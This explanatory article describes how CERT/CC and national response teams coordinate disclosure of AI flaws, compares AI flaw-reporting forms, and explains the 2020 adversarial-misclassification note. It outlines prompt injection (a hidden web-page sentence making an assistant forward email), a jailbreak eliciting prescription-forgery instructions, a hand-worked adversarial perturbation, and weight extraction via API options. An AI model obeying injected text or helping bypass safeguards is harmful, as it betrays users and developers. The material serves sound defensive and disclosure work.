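# How CERT/CC and national cyber response teams handle reports of machine-learning flaws

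## How a vulnerability report is coordinated

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a team of security analysts at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in Pittsburgh. When someone finds a security flaw in a product and cannot resolve it directly with the maker, CERT/CC passes the report to the affected companies, helps decide when to make the flaw public, and publishes an advisory. National teams in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere do similar work. Their procedures were developed for ordinary software, but since 2020 they have also received reports of flaws in machine-learning models, such as image classifiers that a slightly altered picture can fool and chatbots whose safety rules can be bypassed with a well-chosen prompt. The SEI set up a dedicated AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. Most of the difficulty with machine-learning reports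 arises where they don't fit the ordinary procedure.

### CERT/CC and the national teams

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created CERT/CC in December 1988, weeks after a self-replicating program had spread through defence and research computers. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with so many kinds of machine and network. The new centre would therefore coordinate outside experts, and would serve as a prototype for similar teams in other communities. The SEI was then, and still is, a federally funded research and development centre, which Carnegie Mellon University runs under contract to the government. The Department of Defense sponsors it. Householder (2022) acknowledges in *Designing Vultron* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has funded CERT/CC's work on disclosures that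 involve several vendors.

A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, receives and responds to reports of security incidents for a defined group, such as a company or a research network. A national CSIRT does this for a country. According to *Coordinator*, a chapter of CERT/CC's online guide, it may sit inside or outside government, but the government must have recognised its role. National teams often also coordinate the response to vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. JPCERT/CC has this position in Japan, NCSC-NL in the Netherlands and CISA in the United States, where CERT/CC works alongside CISA as a university group with no regulatory power over vendors. Large vendors also run their own product security incident response teams to receive reports about their products.

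A finder can report a flaw directly to the vendor, and CERT/CC recommends a good-faith attempt to do so before anyone publishes. It also gives several reasons for involving a coordinator. First-time finders may not know how disclosure works, and experienced ones may not have the months it can take to pursue a vendor. A flaw in a shared component can affect many vendors at once. Finder and vendor may also disagree about whether the reported behaviour is reproducible, whether it affects security, how much to publish, and when. A third party with no product to defend can often calm these disputes. Disagreements over reproducibility and security relevance tend to be especially sharp in reports about machine-learning models.

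### One bug from report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the vendor privately first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Householder, repeating a passage from CERT/CC's guide, reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of a vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard to divide the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

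In an invented example, a small company called Tarn maintains a free library that decodes image files. Printer makers, a photo site and a supplier of hospital records software build the library into their products. A graduate student discovers that version 3.2 never checks a length value stored in each file. A false value makes the library write past the end of its reserved memory, so an attacker can craft a file that runs commands on any machine that opens it. The student emails Tarn twice, gets no reply, and reports the flaw to CERT/CC.

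The student reports the flaw through a web form on VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where CERT/CC handles its cases. No account is needed, according to the entry page, CERT/CC's *VINCE*. By submitting the form, the student agrees that CERT/CC has the final decision on coordination and on anything that appears on its own site. The student still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time.

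**Validation.** An analyst now tries to confirm the finding. In this case that takes minutes, because the student attached the malformed file and version 3.2 crashes whenever the analyst opens it. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure*, some reports describe the problem so loosely that reproducing it is difficult or impossible.

CERT/CC may turn down a valid report because the severity is low or because its staff have no time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the decision generally depends on the problem's scope and severity and on whether the centre's involvement would help. A flaw in a widely used library whose maintainer does not respond is a good candidate, so CERT/CC accepts the case.

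The analyst finds an engineer at Tarn and adds the company to the case on VINCE, where the finder, vendors and coordinators share one discussion. CERT/CC moved to this arrangement partly so that coordinators would not have to moderate every exchange in cases with many vendors. Who else belongs in the discussion depends on how the flaw spreads. Tarn's library has what CERT/CC calls a vertical supply chain, in which one company writes the fix and the others must then update their products. If the flaw were in a communication protocol that dozens of firms had each implemented themselves, the chain would be horizontal, and every firm would have to write its own fix.

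Everyone in the case now keeps the matter private for an agreed period, called the embargo. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, after which it publishes whether or not a patch exists. Under its policy, the 45 days start with the initial report, but in the centre's step-by-step account they start with the first attempt to contact the vendor. CERT/CC considers 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organisation and sees little gain in a shorter one. It also rejects indefinite silence, because finders who get no answer often feel driven to publish to make the vendor act. The date moves earlier if there is evidence of attacks, and later if the flaw requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. If Tarn had never replied, CERT/CC would have tried to alert the printer makers and the others itself, sent Tarn a reminder, and published.

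**Fix.** Tarn adds the missing length check and prepares version 3.3, which the student tests. With CERT/CC's help, Tarn then passes the patch privately to the companies that use the library, so their updates can be ready on the same day. But CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British teams, warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

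One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft advisory to Tarn and the student for comment. On the publication date, CERT/CC and Tarn each publish, and the student usually does too. Hospitals and printer owners then have to install the update, and the coordinator has no part in this.

### The vulnerability note

CERT/CC publishes its advisories as vulnerability notes, each with a number beginning VU#. A note describes the flaw, what an attacker could gain from it and what to do about it. It also lists the vendors CERT/CC had reason to be concerned about, with a status for each.

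The default vendor status is "Unknown", which CERT/CC uses when a vendor has not answered or could not be reached. Vendors may also choose it while they investigate, or when their own definitions differ from CERT/CC's. "Affected" requires strong evidence, such as the vendor's own acknowledgement. According to CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, a company should mark itself Affected even if it has already fixed the product, no longer supports it, or has decided not to fix it, since other people may still be running the old version. Tarn therefore stays Affected after releasing version 3.3. For "Not Affected", CERT/CC generally takes the vendor's word unless it has strong evidence to the contrary. Vendors can add a statement, which CERT/CC prints verbatim even when it disagrees, and CERT/CC can attach an addendum giving its own view.

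Real cases are messier than Tarn's. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) concerns archive and packaging tools that compare file names byte by byte, although Apple's file system treats certain different spellings, such as "ß" and "ss", as the same name. An attacker can use the mismatch to get a file past an exclusion rule. The note lists Apple as Not Affected. The Apache Commons project, listed as Unknown, said the finding was not a vulnerability in its code and that any problem lay in the programs that use that code. Denoland is also listed as Unknown because it sent no statement, even though the note includes an identifier for a flaw in its Deno software and links to Deno's public advisory. A vendor's status therefore depends partly on whether it replied. CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May 2026 and published the note on 16 November,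 180 days later, which is four times the default period.

CERT/CC released VINCE, the platform behind these notes, in 2020, with CISA as sponsor. On 17 September 2026 CISA opened a successor, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. French (2026) reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that the new system would replace the old one and that active cases would move across within weeks. Closed cases stay on the old system. According to Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, anyone reporting to CISA should now use VINCE-NT, which replaces VINCE's terms "vendor", "product" and "finder" with "supplier", "component" and "reporter". It is less clear how the change affects reports made to CERT/CC itself. In mid-November 2026 the centre was still publishing notes on its own site, with its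 own reporting form and a link to VINCE.

### Identifiers and rankings

The flaw in Tarn's library also needs a CVE ID (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Only a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, can issue one. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products, and CERT/CC prefers to let them assign the ID. CERT/CC assigns it when no affected vendor is a CNA, when the vendor's CNA declines or is unable to act, or when several vendors are involved and it is unclear who should assign it. Tarn is not a CNA, so CERT/CC assigns the ID. The record then goes to the public CVE List and from there to the US National Vulnerability Database.

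Scanning tools look mostly for flaws already listed in vulnerability databases, and CISA and its partners describe CVE records as a prerequisite for the US government's response. A flaw without a CVE ID is easy to miss, which is one reason people argue over whether a flaw in a trained model counts as a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

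One tool for deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity. An analyst rates the flaw's technical impact and how easily an attacker could exploit it, and a formula turns the ratings into a number from 0 to 10. CERT/CC published CVSS scores for some years and stopped when it released VINCE in May 2020. Part of the problem is that severity depends on where the software runs. CERT/CC had scored the metrics that describe the user's environment against something like the whole internet, and told readers to work out their own values. A hospital and a hobbyist running Tarn's library would have seen the same published score.

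CERT/CC's analysts developed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), that produces a decision. Vendors, users and coordinators have separate decision trees because they face different choices. The coordinator's tree includes questions such as whether the report is already public, whether anyone has contacted the supplier, how credible the report is and how the supplier has responded. The answers lead the coordinator to decline, track or coordinate the case. For the student's report (private, credible, widely shared code, no reply from Tarn), they point towards coordinating. CISA uses SSVC to set priorities for repairs in federal civilian agencies.

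### Models and the ways to attack them

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. To make a trained model, developers choose a general mathematical form with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and run an automatic procedure that changes the weights over many examples until the outputs are close enough to what the developers want. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. A language model takes text and returns more text, usually choosing each word with some randomness. No single line of code contains the classifier's rule for recognising a stop sign, so developers cannot fix a wrong label by correcting one line.

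An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives output its developer meant it to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. A hidden sentence on a web page might cause an assistant summarising the page to forward the user's email. People often confuse the last two terms, but the user is usually the one trying to get round the rules in a jailbreak and may be the victim in a prompt injection.

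### What the process assumes

Tarn's bug was easy to coordinate partly because there was a company to write to. Dealing with a vendor is not always simple for CERT/CC, even with conventional products, and its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* compares new vendors' reactions to a first report with the stages of grief. A product built on another firm's model adds a difficulty, because the vendor may receive the model in a form it cannot readily inspect.

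The student and the analyst were testing the same software, because version 3.2 is the same file on every machine. A note can therefore tell readers which versions to replace. The operator of an online model, by contrast, can change it without changing its name, and outsiders may see only its inputs and outputs. The malformed file also crashed the library on every attempt, so nobody had to argue about how many crashes would be enough to confirm the fault.

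A patch that added one check removed the flaw, the student could confirm that it was gone, and the 45 days before disclosure had an obvious purpose. CERT/CC has found that expectations about disclosure vary more in the AI community than among other software makers, and it says it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean in AI.

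## How reports of AI flaws reach CERT/CC

CERT/CC takes reports of AI flaws, including jailbreaks, through the same form as reports of ordinary software bugs. When Carnegie Mellon University announced AISIRT in 2023, it directed anyone who had found an attack on an AI system, or a vulnerability in one, to the page with that form. In July 2026 a group of researchers opened a second route, a website called FLARE-AI that produces one report for many recipients, including CERT/CC.

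### CERT/CC's form

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* begins with the product and its version. Its example products are a router and an office program. A reporter who doesn't know the version can enter "unknown". The reporter then describes the flaw, the access or other conditions an attack requires, and what the attacker gains, in boxes of up to 20,000 characters. CERT/CC also asks which tools or techniques the reporter used, and accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes.

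A reporter can describe a jailbreak in these boxes, but the instructions do not mention the details that matter most for a model, such as the exact prompt, the settings, or how many attempts succeeded. The version box is a particular problem because Claude, Anthropic's family of models, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface, or inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access route and, because local laws may apply, the location. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

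CERT/CC's instructions are also written for reports about one product at a time. A reporter may describe several vulnerabilities in a single submission if they affect the same product. The instructions do not cover a single flaw that affects many products, such as a jailbreak that works on chatbots from several companies.

Reporters can use a pseudonym and a throwaway email address. Unless they ask it not to, CERT/CC passes their contact details to vendors and credits them in anything it publishes. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, someone who reports without a VINCE account cannot take part in coordinating the case, but can gain access later by creating an account with the same email address. Taking part matters more than usual for a model flaw, because the vendor is likely to ask how the finder produced the result.

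According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the reporter receives a tracking number by email after submitting a report. The report is "Pending" while the coordinators decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC has listed the reporter's wish to remain anonymous as a consideration in that decision, along with the general reasons for involving a coordinator.

According to a notice on the form, people may still contact the SEI and use the old VINCE portal, but since 17 November 2026 reports meant for CISA have had to go through its new portal, VINCE-NT. An AI researcher who wants both CERT/CC and CISA involved may now have to file twice.

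### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared CERT/CC's form with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. AI developers run four of the 12, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. Besides those of CERT/CC and CISA, the remaining systems are an incident-sharing form run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation; 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for AI; three public databases of AI failures; and a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has no public submission form yet. The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, counting the fields and recording what each system accepts and what its operator does with a report.

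The table gives their figures for the two coordinating bodies and the developers. A range means that some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Form | Systems covered | Scope | Required fields | All fields | Anonymity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerability | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | Security incident | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| Anthropic (run by HackerOne) | Anthropic's | Vulnerability | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
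| Google (AI bug bounty) | Google's | Vulnerability | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (run by Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | Vulnerability | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI (content reports) | OpenAI's | Safety incident | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |

The comparison between CERT/CC and CISA covers forms with different purposes. CISA has several forms, and the researchers chose the one that organisations use to report cyber incidents, especially those affecting government and critical infrastructure. Someone who has found a jailbreak that nobody has yet used in an attack has no incident to report. Vulnerability reports go to CISA through a different channel, so the length of the incident form is little evidence of how hard it is to submit one.

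CERT/CC's form is longer than any of the developers' forms, probably in part because a developer already knows what the product is and who makes it. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form is the shortest of the 12, with seven fields, while MITRE's has 53. A short form leaves the recipient to ask for more information later. According to the researchers, more information speeds up triage (sorting reports by urgency and by who should deal with them), but people are less likely to finish a longer form.

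Coordinators and developers also said it is critical for triage to know whether a reporter has already published a flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this. Whether a report is already public is also one of the questions in the decision tree CERT/CC uses to choose cases. However, CERT/CC's form has no fixed list of flaw types, so two people may describe the same jailbreak in quite different words, and a computer would have trouble matching their reports.

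The survey also found a gap in reporting guidance that is specific to generative models. An image generator can produce child sexual abuse material, and in many places possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime, whatever the sender's purpose. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives reporters guidance on this. CERT/CC and CISA give none, so a well-meaning finder could attach an illegal file to a vulnerability report.

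### Why many findings never reach a coordinator

In conversations with researchers who look for AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues found that many did not know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. AI researchers were also less aware of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts were. The paper gives no numbers, and the conversations were not a representative sample of the field, so the finding is an informed impression. It is still plausible, because software security experts have had decades to become familiar with these organizations, while many people who study language models have never had a reason to report a bug.

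People who do look for a reporting channel often find several, with unclear boundaries between them. Developers commonly have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its bug bounty, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has more than one channel for the same category of problem. As a result, according to the researchers, people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

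Reporting a flaw to the right company does not guarantee an answer either. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes how Boucher and colleagues told several companies that their commercial language-processing models were vulnerable to a single imperceptible change in how a text was encoded, and received little response. CERT/CC recommends a coordinator for this kind of stalemate.

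Some finders also sort their results before reporting anything, and flaws they don't consider security matters may never reach a coordinator. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, much as a conventional security researcher would. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* counts a finding as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable and likely to help malicious actors cause concrete harm soon, and if a specific, feasible fix exists. A small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards qualify, such as universal jailbreaks, which work across a broad range of requests. Transluce classes most of its findings about model behaviour as "behavioral flaws" instead. Other evaluators may classify their findings differently.

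The hardest flaws to report are those that carry over from one company's model to another's. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to file with each affected developer. Reporting a flaw that affects Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would mean filling in at least 17 fields across three websites, even using the shortest vulnerability forms, and each site has its own rules about publication. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people report to only one developer. Three of the four developers' systems in the survey have stated processes for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure, but the researchers saw little evidence that developers make reports public or give them to competitors.

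CERT/CC could do much of this work for the finder, because contacting all the affected vendors is already part of its job. The finder would then file one submission with 13 required fields instead of the separate ones. But this works only if the finder knows CERT/CC exists and sees the flaw as a vulnerability.

### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for a standard AI flaw report and a new Disclosure Coordination Center to send it to everyone concerned. FLARE-AI (short for "Flaw Reporting for AI") provides the standard report and routes it, but relies on existing organisations to receive and coordinate reports. Gregory Strom and Lauren McIlvenny, who co-wrote the paper, work at the SEI.

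Between June and August 2025 the team showed early versions of the form to 49 experts from 32 organisations, including two from CERT/CC, one from CISA and nine from AI developers. Security researchers tried it on flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted few questions, while recipients wanted a lot of detail. The coordinating bodies asked for compatibility with CVE and with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of the errors that cause vulnerabilities. They also found the phrase "real-world" incident ambiguous, so the team changed the wording to ask whether harm had already occurred.

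Suppose a researcher finds a passage of odd-looking text that, added to a request, makes chatbots from three companies explain how to forge a prescription. On FLARE-AI the researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the report stops and the site directs them to the appropriate authorities. The first two answers determine which questions come next and whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Our researcher answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the form includes questions about how an attacker might use the text. The researcher does not have to decide whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability", the word that defines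 the scope of CERT/CC's form.

The researcher then names the affected systems, or selects "unknown" if they can't identify the model. The site links to each developer's usage policies to help the researcher judge whether the behaviour breaks a rule. According to the paper, only six fields are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the classification, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The longest version of the form has 30 fields, including several optional ones that CERT/CC's instructions do not mention, such as a session identifier that lets the developer look up its own logs, and statistics on how reliably the flaw appears. At the suggestion of academic researchers, reporters rate harm to individuals separately from harm to society. Excessive flattery by a chatbot, for instance, might do little damage in one conversation but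 a lot across millions.

FLARE-AI saves the answers as a report in JSON, a text format in which every item has a machine-readable label. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links between items, such as from the model to its developer. The paper includes a sample report about the theft of part of a model. The attacker used two options in OpenAI's programming interface, one that returned the probabilities of candidate words and one that adjusted them. By combining the answers to many queries, the attacker recovered the complete last layer of weights of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The sample lists the severity as "high", gives the method, and describes the broken policy as an implicit expectation that weights stay secret. That wording would fit CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which also covers implicit policies.

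The sample reporter plans to publish within 30 days, but CERT/CC's default is 45, so a report with the same plan would conflict with that default. The coordinator would see the conflict when the report arrives, because publication plans have their own field.

In the eighth and last step, the site suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. It selects the developers of any models the reporter has named, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases if harm has occurred. The reporter can change the selection, or download the file and send it by hand. By default the site keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could target. Incident databases receive only public information, while developers receive the full technical details.

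The software converts reports for CERT/CC into the centre's own format. Strom did the back-end work that connects FLARE-AI to VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When a report arrives in VINCE, CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review it and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build other firms' models into their products). CERT/CC judges these reports as it does any others and can decline them.

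McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, sees the main benefit in what happens after that review. She says a person who spots a problem in one model isn't checking whether other vendors' systems share it. CERT/CC can look across vendors, assign CVE IDs and publish vulnerability notes. Her argument is strongest for flaws that share a cause. It also depends on analysts being able to test several companies' models and on those companies cooperating, and a better form can't ensure either.

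### What FLARE-AI has yet to show

At its launch on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that the routing was still being completed. For other recipients, the site produced a downloadable report and a list of places to send it. Carnegie Mellon names VINCE as one of the working pathways, although McIlvenny describes the benefits of the connection in the future tense.

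The researchers have no results yet on whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage, and they leave both questions for later study. So far they have only feedback from the trial sessions, which led them to fix unclear terms and add missing options. In their survey, FLARE-AI collects more kinds of information than any of the 12 existing systems, but they chose the categories and built the tool, so this is weak evidence that it is useful to recipients. Most of the people they consulted worked in North America and Europe.

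More reports could also be a burden. Security researchers warned the team that people might submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts or outputs, and that software looking for exact matches would miss the repeats. They suggested comparing reports by meaning instead. If one click can send a report to a dozen organisations, each may have to find the repeats separately. CERT/CC already turns down valid reports when it lacks the staff.

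Carnegie Mellon says that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of a reporting chain that includes a planned federal clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The clearinghouse is probably Gold Eagle, the subject of Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. Experts told Geller that the government's promises about the programme were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle is easy to confuse with FLARE-AI, but it uses AI as a tool for handling vulnerabilities. A jailbreak report concerns a flaw in the AI itself, so it needs different evidence and often a different kind of fix.

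The number and kinds of AI reports CERT/CC receives are harder to establish. Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the FLARE-AI link gives neither a total nor the number of reports that have arrived through the new route. Counting published vulnerability notes would miss every report that CERT/CC declined or that ended without a note. McIlvenny thinks it likely that many AI flaws have gone unreported. She is well placed to judge what reaches the SEI, but nobody has a count of the flaws that finders kept to themselves or posted online.

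## The 2020 vulnerability note on adversarial misclassification

On 19 March 2020, about three years before the SEI set up AISIRT, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a vulnerability note that describes a flaw in machine learning itself and names no product. Anyone who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent can make it give a wrong answer of their choosing. Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks, which are used for most image recognition and today's chatbots.

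Vulnerability notes usually thank the person who found the flaw, but in this one CERT/CC instead pointed readers to two surveys of academic research on fooling classifiers, a field that was already about fifteen years old. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote the note.

### The formal statement

CERT/CC defined the flaw mathematically. The symbols are easier to follow with an example, such as a program that reads handwritten digits.

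| Symbol | Meaning | In the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | An input, as a list of numbers | The brightness of each pixel |
| $y$ | The label of that input | "7" |
| $f$ | The general form of the model | A neural network that takes an image and returns a label |
| $\theta$ | The model's weights | Perhaps a few hundred thousand numbers |
| $L$ | The loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is | High if the network is confident that a 7 is a 1 |
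| $\theta_\star$ | The weights with the lowest expected loss | The best possible digit reader of this form |
| $\hat\theta$ | The weights that training actually finds | The digit reader that the developer ships |
| $x'$, $y'$ | The attacker's altered input, and the wrong label it receives | A slightly changed image of a 7, and "1" |
| $\varepsilon$ | The limit on the difference between $x$ and $x'$ | A small change in brightness |

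Training looks for the weights that make the loss as low as possible on average:

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L(f(\theta, x), y)$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average over all the images and labels the program might be given. CERT/CC's example of a loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A network that gave the right digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

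Finding $\theta_\star$ for a neural network would usually take an impossible amount of computing. Gradient descent starts from roughly random weights, calculates which way to move each one to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats. The note covers the stochastic version, which uses only a small random batch of examples at each step. Training stops at a good-enough approximation, $\hat\theta$, and CERT/CC calls the resulting model, $f(\hat\theta, \cdot)$, the fitted neural network.

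The vulnerability is in the trained network. Given an image $x$ that the network labels $y$, an attacker can find an image $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than $\varepsilon$ but receives a label $y'$ that the attacker chooses. CERT/CC did not specify how to measure the difference. Researchers often use the largest change to any single pixel.

This definition attributes the flaw to gradient descent, but the formula gives no reason to think the perfect weights $\theta_\star$ would be safer. The average loss reflects images as they ordinarily occur, and $x'$ would almost never occur by chance, so a network could misclassify it and still have the lowest possible average loss. Other types of model have the same weakness. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes attacks on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier usually trained by other methods, and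 extends the technique to any classifier whose score has a gradient. CERT/CC acknowledged that other machine-learning systems exist and limited the note to those trained by gradient descent.

### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose the classifier distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in images of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel by its own weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It labels the image a 3 if the score is positive and an 8 if it is negative. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and a particular image of a 3 scores +2.0.

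The attacker wants to push the score below zero without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every pixel then lowers the score, and the total drop is

$$\varepsilon \times 784 \times 0.05 = 39.2\,\varepsilon$$

The label flips once this exceeds 2.0, which happens when $\varepsilon$ is just over 0.051. At exactly 0.051 the score is still barely positive, at +0.0008. In an ordinary image file, where brightness runs from 0 to 255, the change is about 13 steps per pixel. A person would see a slightly grainy 3. (A pixel that is already black cannot get any darker, so a real image might need a somewhat larger change.)

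If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.051 with equal probability, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.07. The attack works because all 784 small changes move the score in the same direction. With twice as many pixels and the same average weight and score, the attacker would need to change each pixel by only half as much.

Neural networks are harder to analyse than the linear classifier. In the linear classifier, each pixel has the same weight in every picture, so the attacker can use the weights to find the most damaging direction in which to change the image and calculate exactly how far to go. A neural network passes the image through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds in much the same way, then applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The influence of one pixel therefore depends on all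 the others.

An attacker who has the network's weights can still search for $x'$ in small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates how the loss for the wanted label $y'$ would change with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and checks that the total change is still within $\varepsilon$. The attacker repeats the calculation because the best direction changes as the image does. This is gradient descent again, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The method often finds a working $x'$ quickly, but not necessarily the one with the smallest change. If it fails, a working $x'$ may still exist, so it is difficult to show that a network is safe.

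According to CERT/CC, information about any part of the process can be enough for an attacker to cause a misclassification, including the training data, the model or the data it handles in use. Attackers with more access generally have less work to do. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

### The note's examples and advice

CERT/CC gave three examples of what an attacker could do:

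- **Speech.** An attacker who can choose the audio clip can make speech recognition software transcribe it as any text they like.
- **Faces.** With specially made eyeglass frames, or by altering a photograph, an attacker can make facial recognition software identify someone as a different person of the attacker's choice, across many photographs and in different lighting.
- **Cars.** In March 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab made Tesla's Autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the surface of a closed road course. In January 2020, researchers demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, which a drone could display.

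These were research demonstrations, and CERT/CC cited no case of a criminal using them. Two of the three, the glasses and the stickers, also fit the formal definition poorly. The definition concerns an $x'$ that is close to $x$, but glasses and stickers are easy to see and change a small part of the picture a great deal. CERT/CC addressed this by stating that the note covered both small perturbations and adversarial examples in the physical world.

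Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that it was unaware of a specific practical solution, and recommended two general measures. It advised organisations to take both.

One is adversarial training and testing. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation, which places an attack inside the training objective:

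$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(\theta, x + \delta), y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights to cope with it. CERT/CC called this the only well-tested defence against such attacks, but warned that it makes them harder without ruling them out. It also listed three free software libraries for testing models against known attacks.

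The other measure is defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with protections that still work if the model is wrong. CERT/CC considered this particularly important for security tools, such as malware detectors, because attackers supply the files they examine. CERT/CC also rejected two popular alternatives, cleaning up inputs before classification and hiding the gradient from the attacker, because neither works against someone who knows about the defence.

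### No vendors, no score and no fix

CERT/CC replaced the usual vendor list with a statement that the advisory was generic, so it had not notified or listed any vendors. Notifying every affected vendor would have been nearly impossible, because practically any company that shipped a neural network was affected and, as CERT/CC pointed out, vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. A carmaker with a lane-keeping model, for example, was never asked to mark itself Affected or Not Affected, and its customers had no entry to check.

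There was no embargo, and nobody was preparing a patch that would have called for one. CERT/CC gives the same date for when the flaw became public and when the note was published, although academics had been publishing these attacks for years.

The severity section is the most misleading part of the note. It shows a CVSS base score of 0, the lowest possible, and every entry in the vector (the list of ratings behind the score) is a dash. Nobody had rated the flaw, but a reader who looks only at the score could conclude that it is harmless. The zero is not specific to machine learning. In CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*, a July 2019 note about a compiler's protection for Arm processors also has a score of 0, while a February 2020 note about Cisco devices has 8.3. Most notes since CERT/CC dropped CVSS in May 2020 have no score, which is clearer.

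An actual rating might not have helped much. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) reports that three of the note's authors and a colleague worked through the CVSS questions later that year and arrived at 10.0, the maximum, which they thought was probably unreasonable too. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm used in both cars and photo albums has no single worst case.

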